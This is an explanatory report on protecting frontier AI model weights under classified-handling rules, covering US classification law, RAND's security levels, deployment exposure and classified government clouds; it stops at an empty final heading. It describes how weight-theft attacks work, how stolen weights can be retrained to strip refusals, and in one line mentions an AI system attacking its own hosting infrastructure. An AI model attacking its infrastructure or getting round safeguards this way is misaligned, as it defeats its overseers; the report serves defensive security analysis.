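# Classified handling and the mass deployment of AI model weights

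## What does classified handling require, and why would anyone apply it to AI model weights?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A computer that loads a file of these weights can run the model. Classified handling is the set of rules a government uses to protect its secrets, covering who may see a document, in which building, and over which network. Some security researchers and defense writers want this kind of protection for the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, because a rival state would gain a great deal by stealing them. But AI companies copy the same weights to many data centers, replace them every few months, and sell hundreds of millions of people access to the models.

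### What a thief gets

Training a frontier model costs far more than answering a question with it. RAND (2024), a nonprofit policy research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A thief who copies the file avoids the training cost but still needs chips to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the software combines the numbers in the file, though an expert might infer it from the file's structure.

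The thief also escapes the company's safeguards. Filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for abuse and the power to close an account all operate outside the weights, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The company also trains the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can keep training it until the refusals weaken or disappear. The company can fix the model on its own servers but cannot recall the stolen copy. Losing these safeguards could be serious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

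The weights file is terabytes in size, which helps the defender because a thief has to move a lot of data and someone may notice. The architecture is so much smaller that an engineer can memorize it. Few jobs require reading the weights in full. These are RAND's reasons for treating weights as the part of an AI system most worth locking up, and they explain why proposals to borrow from the handling of state secrets usually begin with the weights.

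### The elements of classified handling

The US system ranks secrets by the harm that a leak would do. The White House's *Classified National Security Information*, a 2009 order also known as Executive Order 13526, defines three levels. Information is "Confidential" if its disclosure could damage national security, "Secret" if the damage could be serious, and "Top Secret" if it could be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage. The levels keep protection in proportion to the potential harm, and an official in doubt between two of them must choose the lower.

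A clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, which makes it easier to punish a leak. Clearances are meant to keep out people whom a foreign service has planted or could bribe or blackmail. RAND lists all three methods among the ways to steal model weights.

Under the order, a clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. The person must also have a need-to-know, meaning a determination that they require that specific information for an authorized government task. This limits the loss if a vetted employee turns against the government or a hacker takes over the employee's account, because the thief can get only what that employee's job required.

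Compartments restrict access further. For some secrets, an agency keeps a list of the individuals allowed access, and a Top Secret clearance does not put anyone on it. Under the order, one form of compartment is the special access program. Unless the president authorizes otherwise, only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create one, normally after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary rules will not protect it. The number of people with access must be "reasonably small".

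Classified handling also covers buildings and machines. A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building that the government has accredited for its most sensitive intelligence. It is built to guard against eavesdropping, and staff leave their phones outside. These precautions protect against devices that already exist. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into. An air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside, stops hackers working from abroad, because an attacker has to get a person or an object across the gap. This barrier is strong but imperfect. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks as a method of attack, and notes that Iran's nuclear program suffered a severe breach despite heavy spending on security.

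Finally, before a computer system may process government information, an official must grant it an authorization to operate. The official reviews how the system is built and configured and formally accepts the risk that remains. This is meant to keep unexamined hardware and software away from secrets. A significant change to the system can require another review.

### Who may classify what

None of this applies to information until someone with the authority classifies it. Executive Order 13526 reserves that power for the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate it in writing. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, confirms that the 2009 order still defines the rules. Classification must meet four conditions.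 The official must hold the authority. The information must be owned, controlled or produced by the government, or produced for it. Its subject must fall in one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or cryptology. Disclosure must threaten damage that the official can describe.

The weights of a commercial model could probably pass the subject test, since the categories include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". They could also pass the damage test if the model were dangerous enough. But they fail the ownership test, because a company that trains a model with its own money, for its own customers, holds information that the government neither owns nor controls. The weights are therefore not classified by default, and no official can classify them. This would change if the government commissioned the model or took control of it.

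American law makes one exception for secrets that private people create. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to generate energy. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) allows the Energy Department to classify such information even when someone generated it privately, without a government contract. Only the secretary or deputy secretary may do so, in writing, and the department must then announce the determination in the Federal Register, though it need not give details. A general-purpose AI model is not data about bombs or reactors, so Congress would most likely have to create a new category to classify private weights in a similar way.

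The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, instead directs agencies to partner with "willing" companies to secure their models. The help includes threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, assistance with vetting staff, and better physical and digital protection for data centers. The public text does not classify private weights, but the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. An executive order signed three days earlier set up a process for measuring the hacking abilities of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this process is classified, while companies' participation in the accompanying review of new models is voluntary. That June, the administration also used a separate power to limit who may use a model.

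### Secret prompts, secret training data and secret weights

Discussions of "classified AI" often run together three situations that call for different protection.

The most common case is an official who wants to put classified documents into a commercial model. The classified information is in the input, and the model may be one that anyone can buy. In a March 30 notice, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that their staff may not enter classified information into an AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such information. The solution is to install a copy of the model on a classified network. Installing it there does not make the weights classified, since the public may be using the same file elsewhere.

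The weights of a model trained on classified data may contain the secrets in another form, because models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. Anyone who can question the model may be able to draw those secrets out. Executive Order 13526 provides for "derivative" classification of new material that restates or paraphrases a secret or generates it "in new form". Weights trained on secret reports might well fit that description, but the order predates the technology and does not mention models. If they do fit, the users themselves need clearance and need-to-know, and a model trained on several compartments would mix information that is supposed to be kept separate.

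In the remaining case, no secret data is involved. The company trained the model on ordinary text and code, and members of the public may use it, but the weights file needs protection because of what the model can do in the wrong hands. Most of the argument over classified-style protection concerns this case, which mass deployment makes hard. An uncleared user can query the model without access to the weights, whereas using a secret paper document means reading it.

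### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

A classification level describes the harm a leak would cause, but does not specify how capable an attacker the protection must withstand. RAND's 2024 study specified this for model weights by sorting attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC) and defining a security level (SL) to match each. Most later writing on the subject uses these terms.

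| Security level | Attacker class | Attackers the level is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | OC2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| SL3 | OC3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which the top nations can mount more than 100 times a year |
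| SL5 | OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, which even they mount rarely |

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. The researchers then generally assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5, so the upper levels, which matter most for the comparison with state secrets, rest on the most disputed judgments. RAND offers the levels as a basis for calibration, not as a compliance standard.

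The requirements rise steeply. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops, and the company tracks its copies. At SL3, authorized staff can reach the weights only through software designed to make copying hard, and the company follows, among other things, a US standard written for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. At SL4, the requirements begin to resemble those for a SCIF, with isolated storage, no personal devices nearby, shielding against the simplest attacks that read a machine's stray emissions, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 is stricter still, and nobody has yet shown that it is compatible with full-scale commercial use.

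### What is publicly known about theft

In 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model that had leaked and could not be recovered, and arguably a second. It cites press accounts of leaks of a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither account describes a foreign intelligence operation, but this is weak reassurance because intrusions by the most advanced groups usually go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted also said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

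Some stronger claims have less public evidence behind them. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) relies on an April 2025 investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that had unusual access to the laboratories. According to Arnold, the investigation found that Chinese intelligence could probably already reach model weights. This finding is a judgment about capability and does not document a particular theft.

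Outsiders have trouble establishing how well companies protect their weights. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such commitments are voluntary. According to an undated essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The essay was written by people who also worked on RAND's scale and were arguing for a government program. Companies also revise these documents often, so the findings are best read as a description of stated plans at the time.

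### The case for treating weights as secrets

Arnold, a political scientist who has written critically about excessive government secrecy, makes the fullest version of the argument. He argues that the leading laboratories are already strategic sites, closer to private nuclear facilities than to drug companies, and that a commercial firm cannot be expected to hold off a determined state alone. He would leave low-risk models alone and have the government enforce secrecy for the weights of an intermediate tier. For the highest tier, he wants government-audited data centers, federally cleared staff, and a new classification system that treats both the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. He adds that secure facilities take years to build, while models improve in months.

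IFP adds an economic reason why companies will not reach this level of security on their own. A firm bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and a firm that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. But IFP proposes less than Arnold does. It wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to require them, because it believes the country would otherwise be years away from being able to protect a model when it suddenly needed to.

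Opponents answer that companies already have every reason to guard their most valuable asset, and that export controls slow China without burdening American firms. A harder objection is that a rival that learns the methods can train its own model without stealing the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale from weights to methods. It reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Methods leak through conversations, documents and departing employees, so protecting them at the upper levels of the scale would mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which would disrupt daily work more than guarding a file does. The case for secret weights is therefore strongest when a rival has enough computing power to run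 a stolen model but lacks the chips or the skill to train a comparable one, and it weakens as the rival's own models catch up.

### Where secrecy and deployment collide

The advocates may be right about the threat, but classified handling protects a secret by limiting four things, and serving a model to the public multiplies each of them.

Classified handling limits who can have access and how many people can have it. A special access program must stay small. Under the need-to-know test in Executive Order 13526, a person must be helping with a governmental function, and running a consumer chatbot is not one. A deployed model needs engineers to tune it, operators to keep it running and technicians to replace failed machines. More users require more machines and more staff, which makes the limits harder to meet.

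Classified handling limits where material can be kept. A document can stay in one vault, but weights have to be loaded into the chips that run the model, so a company that wants more capacity loads them into more chips, usually in more buildings and often in more than one country.

Classified handling restricts connections, and an air-gapped model can serve only people with access to the isolated system. RAND's study assumes that commercial models must be available online and acknowledges that this limits how far they can be isolated.

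Classified handling also limits changes. An authorization to operate covers a system that someone has examined. Officials normally mark a secret for declassification after ten years if they cannot set an earlier date, but a frontier model may be obsolete within one year. Its developer keeps producing new checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), and each one that goes into service has to be sent over some connection, under supervision, to every building where the model runs.

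## Who and what touches the weights of a model served to hundreds of millions of people?

People who use ChatGPT and Gemini never hold the models' weights. OpenAI (2026), in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September. PPC Land (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, a looser measure because it includes people who open the app only once a month.

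Many people and programs use a model's weights, but they need different kinds of access. Reading the weights means handling the numbers themselves in a form that someone could copy, whereas running the model means only sending it an input and receiving the output. A need-to-know rule for weights would limit reading to those whose work requires it, so its burden depends on the number of readers at each stage of a checkpoint's life.

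### Training and testing

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange updates to the weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very little bandwidth to the outside could still serve text, but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Training therefore tends to be concentrated in a few big data centers, though better methods of distributing it may change that.

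The training program continuously reads and rewrites the weights, and periodically saves a checkpoint so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. The engineers in charge mostly watch graphs of the model's progress and restart the program when it fails. They need permission to start a job that loads the weights, but a company could give them that permission without letting them download the weights.

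Post-training turns the raw model into a product by teaching it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work through long tasks. This stage creates many copies of the weights, because several teams start from the same checkpoint and train variants, most of which they later discard. In reinforcement learning, where training rewards the model's successful attempts at a task, some machines run the model to produce attempts while others update the weights, so updated weights are repeatedly copied between them. A few people have reason to read the weights themselves, such as researchers who study a model's inner workings and engineers who repair a faulty run. Most of their colleagues only need to start jobs and look at the results.

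Evaluators, who test what a model can do and how it misbehaves, can usually work by running it. They may need a version without its safeguards, or a look at its intermediate calculations, but the company can provide both without moving the weights. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a prospectus in October before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that the company will accept outside evaluators embedded in its work. These evaluators would need desks and permissions, but most would not need the weights.

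The same prospectus gives a rare public count of Anthropic's staff, which grew from 178 in 2023 to about 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to *Anthropic招股书里的秘密* (梁, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The total includes sales and legal staff, who have no reason to access the weights. Still, more than four in five employees have joined since the end of 2024, so any list of people with access would need constant revision.

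A list of people would also leave out the software agents that write and test code, which need accounts and permissions as employees do. AI now writes 90% of Anthropic's code, 梁 reports, and the average engineer produced more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some of the code that agents write runs the systems that store and move weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank the most useful security work. Studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it came fifth for cost-effectiveness. An agent with permission to start training jobs is in much the same position as an engineer with that permission, but a company can run thousands of agents at once.

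### From one file to thousands of copies

Engineers have to prepare a finished checkpoint before it can serve customers cheaply. They usually compress it by storing each number less precisely, decide how to divide it among chips, and adapt it to the hardware. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips while many other data centers use Nvidia's, so a company that rents from several suppliers may need several versions of the same model. The conversion programs must read every number in the file. The team that maintains them can be small and needs to see the weights only when something goes wrong.

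The company then sends the prepared files to the data centers where the model will run, many of which belong to other companies. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply it with computing power and compete with it. Anthropic expects to pay a fourth supplier, SpaceX, up to $3.1 billion a month under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. When a contract like this ends, the company has to make sure that no copy of the weights remains on the supplier's machines.

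Demand for computing power would make it hard for Anthropic to turn down a building because its guards or network fell short of a military standard. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company has at times sought more computing power than cloud companies would sell it. It has also leased equipment for about $125.2 billion over five years, and it hopes eventually to run millions of copies of Claude at once, each working on a long assignment. The company is expanding its own data centers as well, and *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes its admission of "limited experience in managing such data center infrastructure projects at scale".

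AI companies rarely publish how many buildings hold a given model, but the research group Epoch AI (2026) has estimated the size of the largest sites in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*. The largest one operating in September was Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. If each AI chip and its share of the surrounding server draws two kilowatts, that is enough power for about 470,000 chips.

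Once the weights file reaches a data center, a loading program copies it into the fast memory attached to the chips, which read the weights for every word they produce. The program that receives users' questions and returns the answers runs close to the weights, and an attacker who takes over the server may be able to reach both. The AI company's operators start and stop the model, the cloud company's administrators control the underlying computers, and technicians in the data center replace broken parts. None of these people needs to read the weights to do their job, but each has some control over a machine that holds them.

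Monitoring for abuse requires even less access. The staff and programs that do it read users' questions and the model's answers, which are sensitive for other reasons but contain no weights. However, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. Anthropic attributes 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who broke its policies or terms, and Fried reports that some outside experts believe much of this was distillation. Revenue over those months was about $33 billion, so these customers spent around $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Restricting access to the weights file does not prevent distillation.

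### How often the work starts again

The leading companies now replace their models after a few months. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI moved at a similar pace. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported test scores for GPT-6 Astra in September in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and by November the testing firm Artificial Analysis had results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of these models may have come out a few weeks before the documents that mention them, but both companies had a newer model within about two months of September.

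Revenue also reflects the pace of model releases. According to 梁, more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from model versions released in the six months to the end of September. Mowshowitz puts revenue for that quarter at $16.8 billion, so those versions earned more than $13 billion.

Every new checkpoint goes through most of these steps again. Further training changes nearly all the weights at least slightly, so the company cannot send out a small patch as it might for ordinary software. Engineers have to compress and adapt the new file for each kind of chip, and testers have to repeat their work because the old results describe a different model. Each data center loads the new file onto some of its machines while the rest keep running the old version, so the company can switch back if something breaks. Customers who have built products around the old model often want it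 to stay available, so the company may run several generations at once. On a classified network, an official might also have to decide whether the new file counts as a significant change to an approved system.

### How fast an old checkpoint stops being worth guarding

The training cost that a rival saves by stealing a checkpoint falls quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continues, matching a model two years later would take one-eighth of the original computing power. For a model that cost $78 million to train, the figure reported for GPT-4, that would be about $10 million, even if chips had not become any cheaper.

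Classification lasts much longer, usually ten years under Executive Order 13526 and up to twenty-five if the information is sensitive enough. Ten years is fifteen halvings, which would cut the cost of matching that $78 million model to about $2,400. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but even a much slower decline would make the secret nearly worthless to a rival long before the ten years ended. In that time, a company that released a model every two months would also have issued 60 successors.

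The order allows a shorter classification period. It tells officials to look first for a specific date or event after which the information will no longer be sensitive. An official could choose the public release of an equally capable model, if there were an agreed way to compare capabilities. Administration would be the harder problem, since a government that classified every checkpoint would have to make and track this judgment for each one.

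Some of the danger does not fade on this schedule. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon remains dangerous however old it is, and secrecy stops being useful only when something equally capable is freely available. An old checkpoint can also help an attacker defeat a newer one's safeguards. If both were built from the same pretrained model, someone with the old weights can search privately for inputs that defeat the old model's safeguards, and some of those inputs may work on the new one. And if the company trained a model on classified documents, the secrets it absorbed remain sensitive for as long as the documents do. The case for long protection is therefore much stronger for a few checkpoints than for most commercial releases.

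### Why serving is the widest exposure and the steadiest target

Training probably exposes the weights to more of a company's own researchers, but serving exposes them to many more machines, buildings and outside firms. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) compares the two stages. During training, the weights change constantly and stay in a few tightly managed places. During serving, finished checkpoints spread across rented chips in shared data centers, where the AI company controls its software but someone else owns the hardware and the network. The weights stay unchanged in the chips' memory through millions of requests.

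Because the weights do not change, an attacker can capture part of the memory today and another part next week, then fit the pieces together. Jain and colleagues consider attackers who control a neighboring computer, a neighboring chip on the same high-speed network, or a device physically inserted into the server. All three see raw data without the software's record of what is stored where. This hardly slows them down, because common serving programs place the weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, and an attacker can work out the model's structure from the arrangement.

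The researchers tested this on their own machines by copying the contents of a chip's memory and rearranging the pieces until the reassembled model gave a known correct answer. With ordinary serving software, they recovered up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours.

Unchanging weights also help the defender, because a program can scatter them across memory and keep a private record of where each piece went. The model runs as before, but an outsider who copies the memory gets fragments in no useful order. With this protection, the attack could not recover even 64 megabytes in the same time. Rearranging the memory took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and doing so once every 1,000 steps of the model's work caused no noticeable delay. This defense would be much harder to run during training, when the weights keep changing.

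The experiment used models with only 8 to 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), far fewer than a frontier model probably has. The attacker searched by trial and error, and matching fragments by statistical patterns in the numbers might work better. Jain and colleagues also assume that nobody has broken into the AI company's serving software. They aim only to make theft more expensive than training an equivalent model, and they present their method as a supplement to confidential computing, in which the chip keeps outsiders away from the data.

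Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues also gave priority to protecting the model while it runs. They ranked the use of confidential computing to protect weights and other components in use fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for a security company that sells services to AI laboratories, though the ranking came from the experts they consulted.

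### A tally for an illustrative model

No company publishes a full account of who and what can access its weights, but a rough one is possible for an imaginary model with 1 billion weekly users. In this example, the owner serves the model with 500 megawatts, a little more than half the capacity of Colossus 2, spread over 20 buildings that belong to four operators. At two kilowatts per chip, that is 250,000 chips. Each running copy of the model occupies 72 chips, the number in a common Nvidia rack, and the weights file takes up two terabytes. The company releases a new checkpoint every two months. The staff figures below are guesses for a company of about 5,000 people, with 100 outside technicians and administrators per building.

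| Who or what | Number | What the role requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1 billion | Answers only |
| Employees who can start jobs that use the weights | 500 | Running the model |
| Employees who can obtain the file | 50 | Reading the weights |
| Outside technicians and administrators | 2,000 | Control of the machines, without reading the weights |
| Buildings that store the file | 20 | Storing and loading the weights |
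| Copies running in chips | About 3,500 | Constant reading by the chips |
| Deliveries of a new checkpoint to a building, per year | 120 | Moving the whole file |
| Loads of a new checkpoint into a set of chips, per year | About 21,000 | Reading the whole file once |

Each release moves about 40 terabytes between buildings, not counting backups or repeated transfers. The number of running copies depends heavily on the size of the model. One that fits on 8 chips would need more than 31,000 copies to fill the same hardware. The 50 employees who can obtain the file would fit easily on a compartment's access list, and the company could probably shorten that list further. The number of outsiders, 2,000, is harder to reduce because most work for other firms and each new building adds more.

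## How large are classified government clouds, and how fast do they change?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the data centers where frontier models run. They also operate others for US intelligence agencies and the military, with cleared staff and no connection to the public internet. These classified cloud regions are the closest working precedent for running commercial technology under government secrecy rules. Their size and how fast their software changes give some idea of how much of the frontier AI business could operate the same way.

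### How the government came to buy classified clouds

The CIA signed the first large contract in early 2013. According to Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014), the agency agreed to pay Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, up to $600 million over as long as ten years for Commercial Cloud Services (C2S), a cloud that all 17 intelligence agencies could share. Intelligence agencies were then spending about $8 billion a year on information technology and could have built their own cloud, but a former official said they wanted to catch up with the commercial market. Amazon owned and maintained the machines, which sat behind the intelligence agencies' firewall.

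The CIA first asked for bids in mid-2012. Competitors protested, and a legal fight with IBM lasted until October 2013. Sverdlik (2014), in *CIA's Amazon Private Cloud Now Online*, reported that the cloud was running by early August 2014, about two years after the first request. Choosing the company took longer than building the cloud.

In late 2020 the CIA replaced the single supplier with five. Under the Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) contract, Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle compete for individual orders over 15 years. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* cites procurement documents that put the contract's value at "tens of billions" of dollars, though the CIA never disclosed a ceiling. A total of $30 billion would average $2 billion a year. Military intelligence units can also buy through C2E, and the Sixteenth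 Air Force has described an office that does so for work up to Top Secret. FedScoop's *Intelligence Community's Commercial Cloud Enterprise* notes that the agencies have said little publicly about the contract, so actual spending is hard to judge.

The Pentagon took longer. It abandoned a plan for a single supplier after a long legal battle, and in December 2022 it divided a new contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Fortune, 2022). The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract has a shared ceiling of $9 billion over three years plus two optional years (Department of Defense, 2024). It covers unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work.

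A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and the Pentagon has spent far less. A senior official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had awarded more than $3 billion in task orders, the individual purchases under the contract. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had legally committed only about $1 billion by September 2026, 55% of it to Amazon. The totals probably differ because a task order's announced value includes later years that the Pentagon has not yet funded. In June 2026 the Department of the Navy announced new task orders with all four companies.

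The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the contract, has asked for bids on a successor worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years. The successor covers work from unclassified to Top Secret, and offers are due October 6 (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). A companion contract for smaller suppliers is due in 2027. DISA had expected to publish the main request in the first quarter of 2026 but did so in September. It had projected an award between April and June 2027 in its *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025), and the late start may delay that.

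These contracts are large for government but small by the standards of frontier AI. Anthropic may pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for computing. At that rate, spending would reach the Pentagon's new ten-year ceiling in seven months.

### Inside a classified region

A cloud region is a group of data centers that a company runs as one unit. According to AWS, Amazon's Top Secret regions are completely isolated, both physically and by network, and cleared US citizens support them around the clock. The regions are far apart so that one can take over if another fails, and each has several groups of data centers. Customers connect over dedicated lines from their own networks. The air gap therefore surrounds the whole system, which may include thousands of connected government computers.

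The Intelligence Community's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Statement of Work* (2020), a draft of the C2E requirements, shows that many of the demands on a provider concern its buildings and staff. The company must get its Secret and Top Secret data centers accredited as SCIFs before service begins. It must also let the government install its own locks and intrusion alarms and carry out on-the-spot inspections. Maintenance workers, including those who service mechanical systems, must have a clearance or be able to get one. They may not wear company logos, which could reveal what the building is for.

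Under the draft, companies also have to answer security questionnaires about their hardware and software suppliers, down to the third level of subcontractors. They place some of their network staff in the government's security operations center. Two competing cloud companies may share a government building, but they have to keep their equipment and designs separate.

Each new site in a classified region must be accredited and have cleared staff before it can hold any data, so the region cannot grow by renting whatever building is available.

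Engineers write most of a classified region's software outside it. Amazon and its rivals develop storage systems, databases and other services for their public clouds, then install copies on the classified side. Amazon's *Security on a global scale* describes a dedicated team that develops and deploys tools on these air-gapped networks. Defense Unicorns, a company that packages software for such networks, explains two ways to get the files across in its guide *Airgap Deployments Are Like Camping*. Staff can copy them to a disc or portable drive and carry it in. Cloud regions often have a cross-domain system, which passes data one way, from the less secret network to the more secret one.

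The package must be complete before it leaves, since a program inside the region cannot fetch missing components from the internet. It may also need changes to work there. Programs find a cloud service at a network address and check its identity using certificates from an authority they trust, and the addresses and authorities are different in a classified region. In Intelligence Community News' *Speed. Security. Simplicity. Rancher Government Transforms Kubernetes Operations in Classified Environments*, a software vendor describes customers who had to rewrite code for this reason. They also worked by hand on jobs that take minutes on a commercial cloud. The vendor had reason to stress the difficulty because it was selling a remedy, first previewed in March 2025. Still, its account shows that these problems persisted more than ten years after the first Top Secret region opened.

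### Why new services arrive late

Moving the files may take a day, but officials also have to approve the service. The Pentagon approves cloud services by Impact Level. Levels 2 to 5 cover unclassified data of increasing sensitivity, and Level 6 covers Secret data. DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) describes two routes. A service that a civilian agency has already approved through FedRAMP, the government's common cloud program, can build on that approval. Otherwise an independent assessor examines the service, and DISA checks the results. If DISA is satisfied, it issues a provisional authorization. Each military organization then decides whether to allow the service in its own systems, and it can reuse DISA's evidence to do so.

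Published times for these steps are old and incomplete. *DOD's cautious path to the cloud* (Nextgov, 2014) reported that FedRAMP approval took three to six months on average and that each higher level added months. A later account said the Pentagon's own assessment took three months at best, if the company submitted good paperwork. A frontier laboratory that needed a new three-month approval for each model would often replace the model before it was approved.

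Intelligence agencies have their own process, described in an Intelligence Community draft. The government decides which services to assess first based on mission need, demand, the quality of the documents and the number of qualified staff the company can spare. Before a company can open its first Secret or Top Secret cloud, it must win a separate order to set up a classified program office, and the government expected to offer those orders about once a year. But the draft anticipated that a restricted but unclassified cloud could start work 45 days after the company submitted its paperwork.

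The same draft sets a narrow standard of "technical parity" with the commercial cloud. It covers new services only if the government prioritizes them as having "mission impact". For services already in place, companies must keep versions and security patches consistent with the commercial cloud. A routine fix should therefore reach a classified region much sooner than a new product, and some products will never arrive because no agency has asked for them.

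The number of approved services reflects this selection. The DoD Cyber Exchange (2025) list of authorized services covers infrastructure, software-building tools and finished applications for Amazon's unclassified government cloud at Levels 4 and 5, but only infrastructure for its Secret region at Level 6. Microsoft announced its Secret regions with more than 35 services, compared with the more than 200 it advertises for its public cloud. Amazon's marketplace for outside vendors' software opened in the Secret region with 170 products from 30 vendors, according to AWS, while the public version lists thousands.

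Competition also came slowly at the upper levels. MeriTalk reported that dozens of products had won approval at lower levels while only Amazon held Level 6. At the time of the C2E awards in 2020, seven years after the CIA first hired Amazon, it was still the only one of the five companies approved up to Top Secret. Microsoft opened Top Secret regions the following year. Some of this delay reflects Amazon's head start and the small number of customers rather than security review.

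Amazon has built at a similar pace, opening four classified regions in eleven years. AWS dates its first Top Secret region to 2014 and its first Secret region to 2017. It later added a second Top Secret region in the western United States, then a second Secret region in 2025. The newest region adds resilience as well as capacity. In a statement published by AWS, the Army's chief information officer described it as a backup site for combat-essential applications.

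### Amazon's plan for 1.3 gigawatts

In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in a much larger expansion, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for US government customers, with construction due to begin in 2026. The capacity is meant for AI and scientific simulation. At two kilowatts per chip, 1.3 gigawatts would power about 650,000 AI chips, more than Colossus 2 could run in September 2026.

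The announcement does not divide the capacity among the Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud holds sensitive but unclassified data, serves customers over ordinary networks and has no air gap. If Amazon put nine-tenths of the new capacity there, the classified regions would gain only 130 megawatts, enough for about 65,000 chips. They would need almost two-fifths of the total to get the 500 megawatts used by the imaginary model with a billion weekly users, and they would have to share that capacity among all agencies and kinds of work.

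Amazon gave no completion date, and a project that breaks ground in 2026 is unlikely to have much capacity running by the end of that year. The $50 billion is therefore more an ambition than an existing system. The plan does show that Amazon expects government demand for air-gapped computing to grow to an industrial scale. If the company builds even half of the planned capacity for classified work, a shortage of power and chips will no longer be the main obstacle to running a large commercial model behind an air gap.

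### How many people use the classified networks

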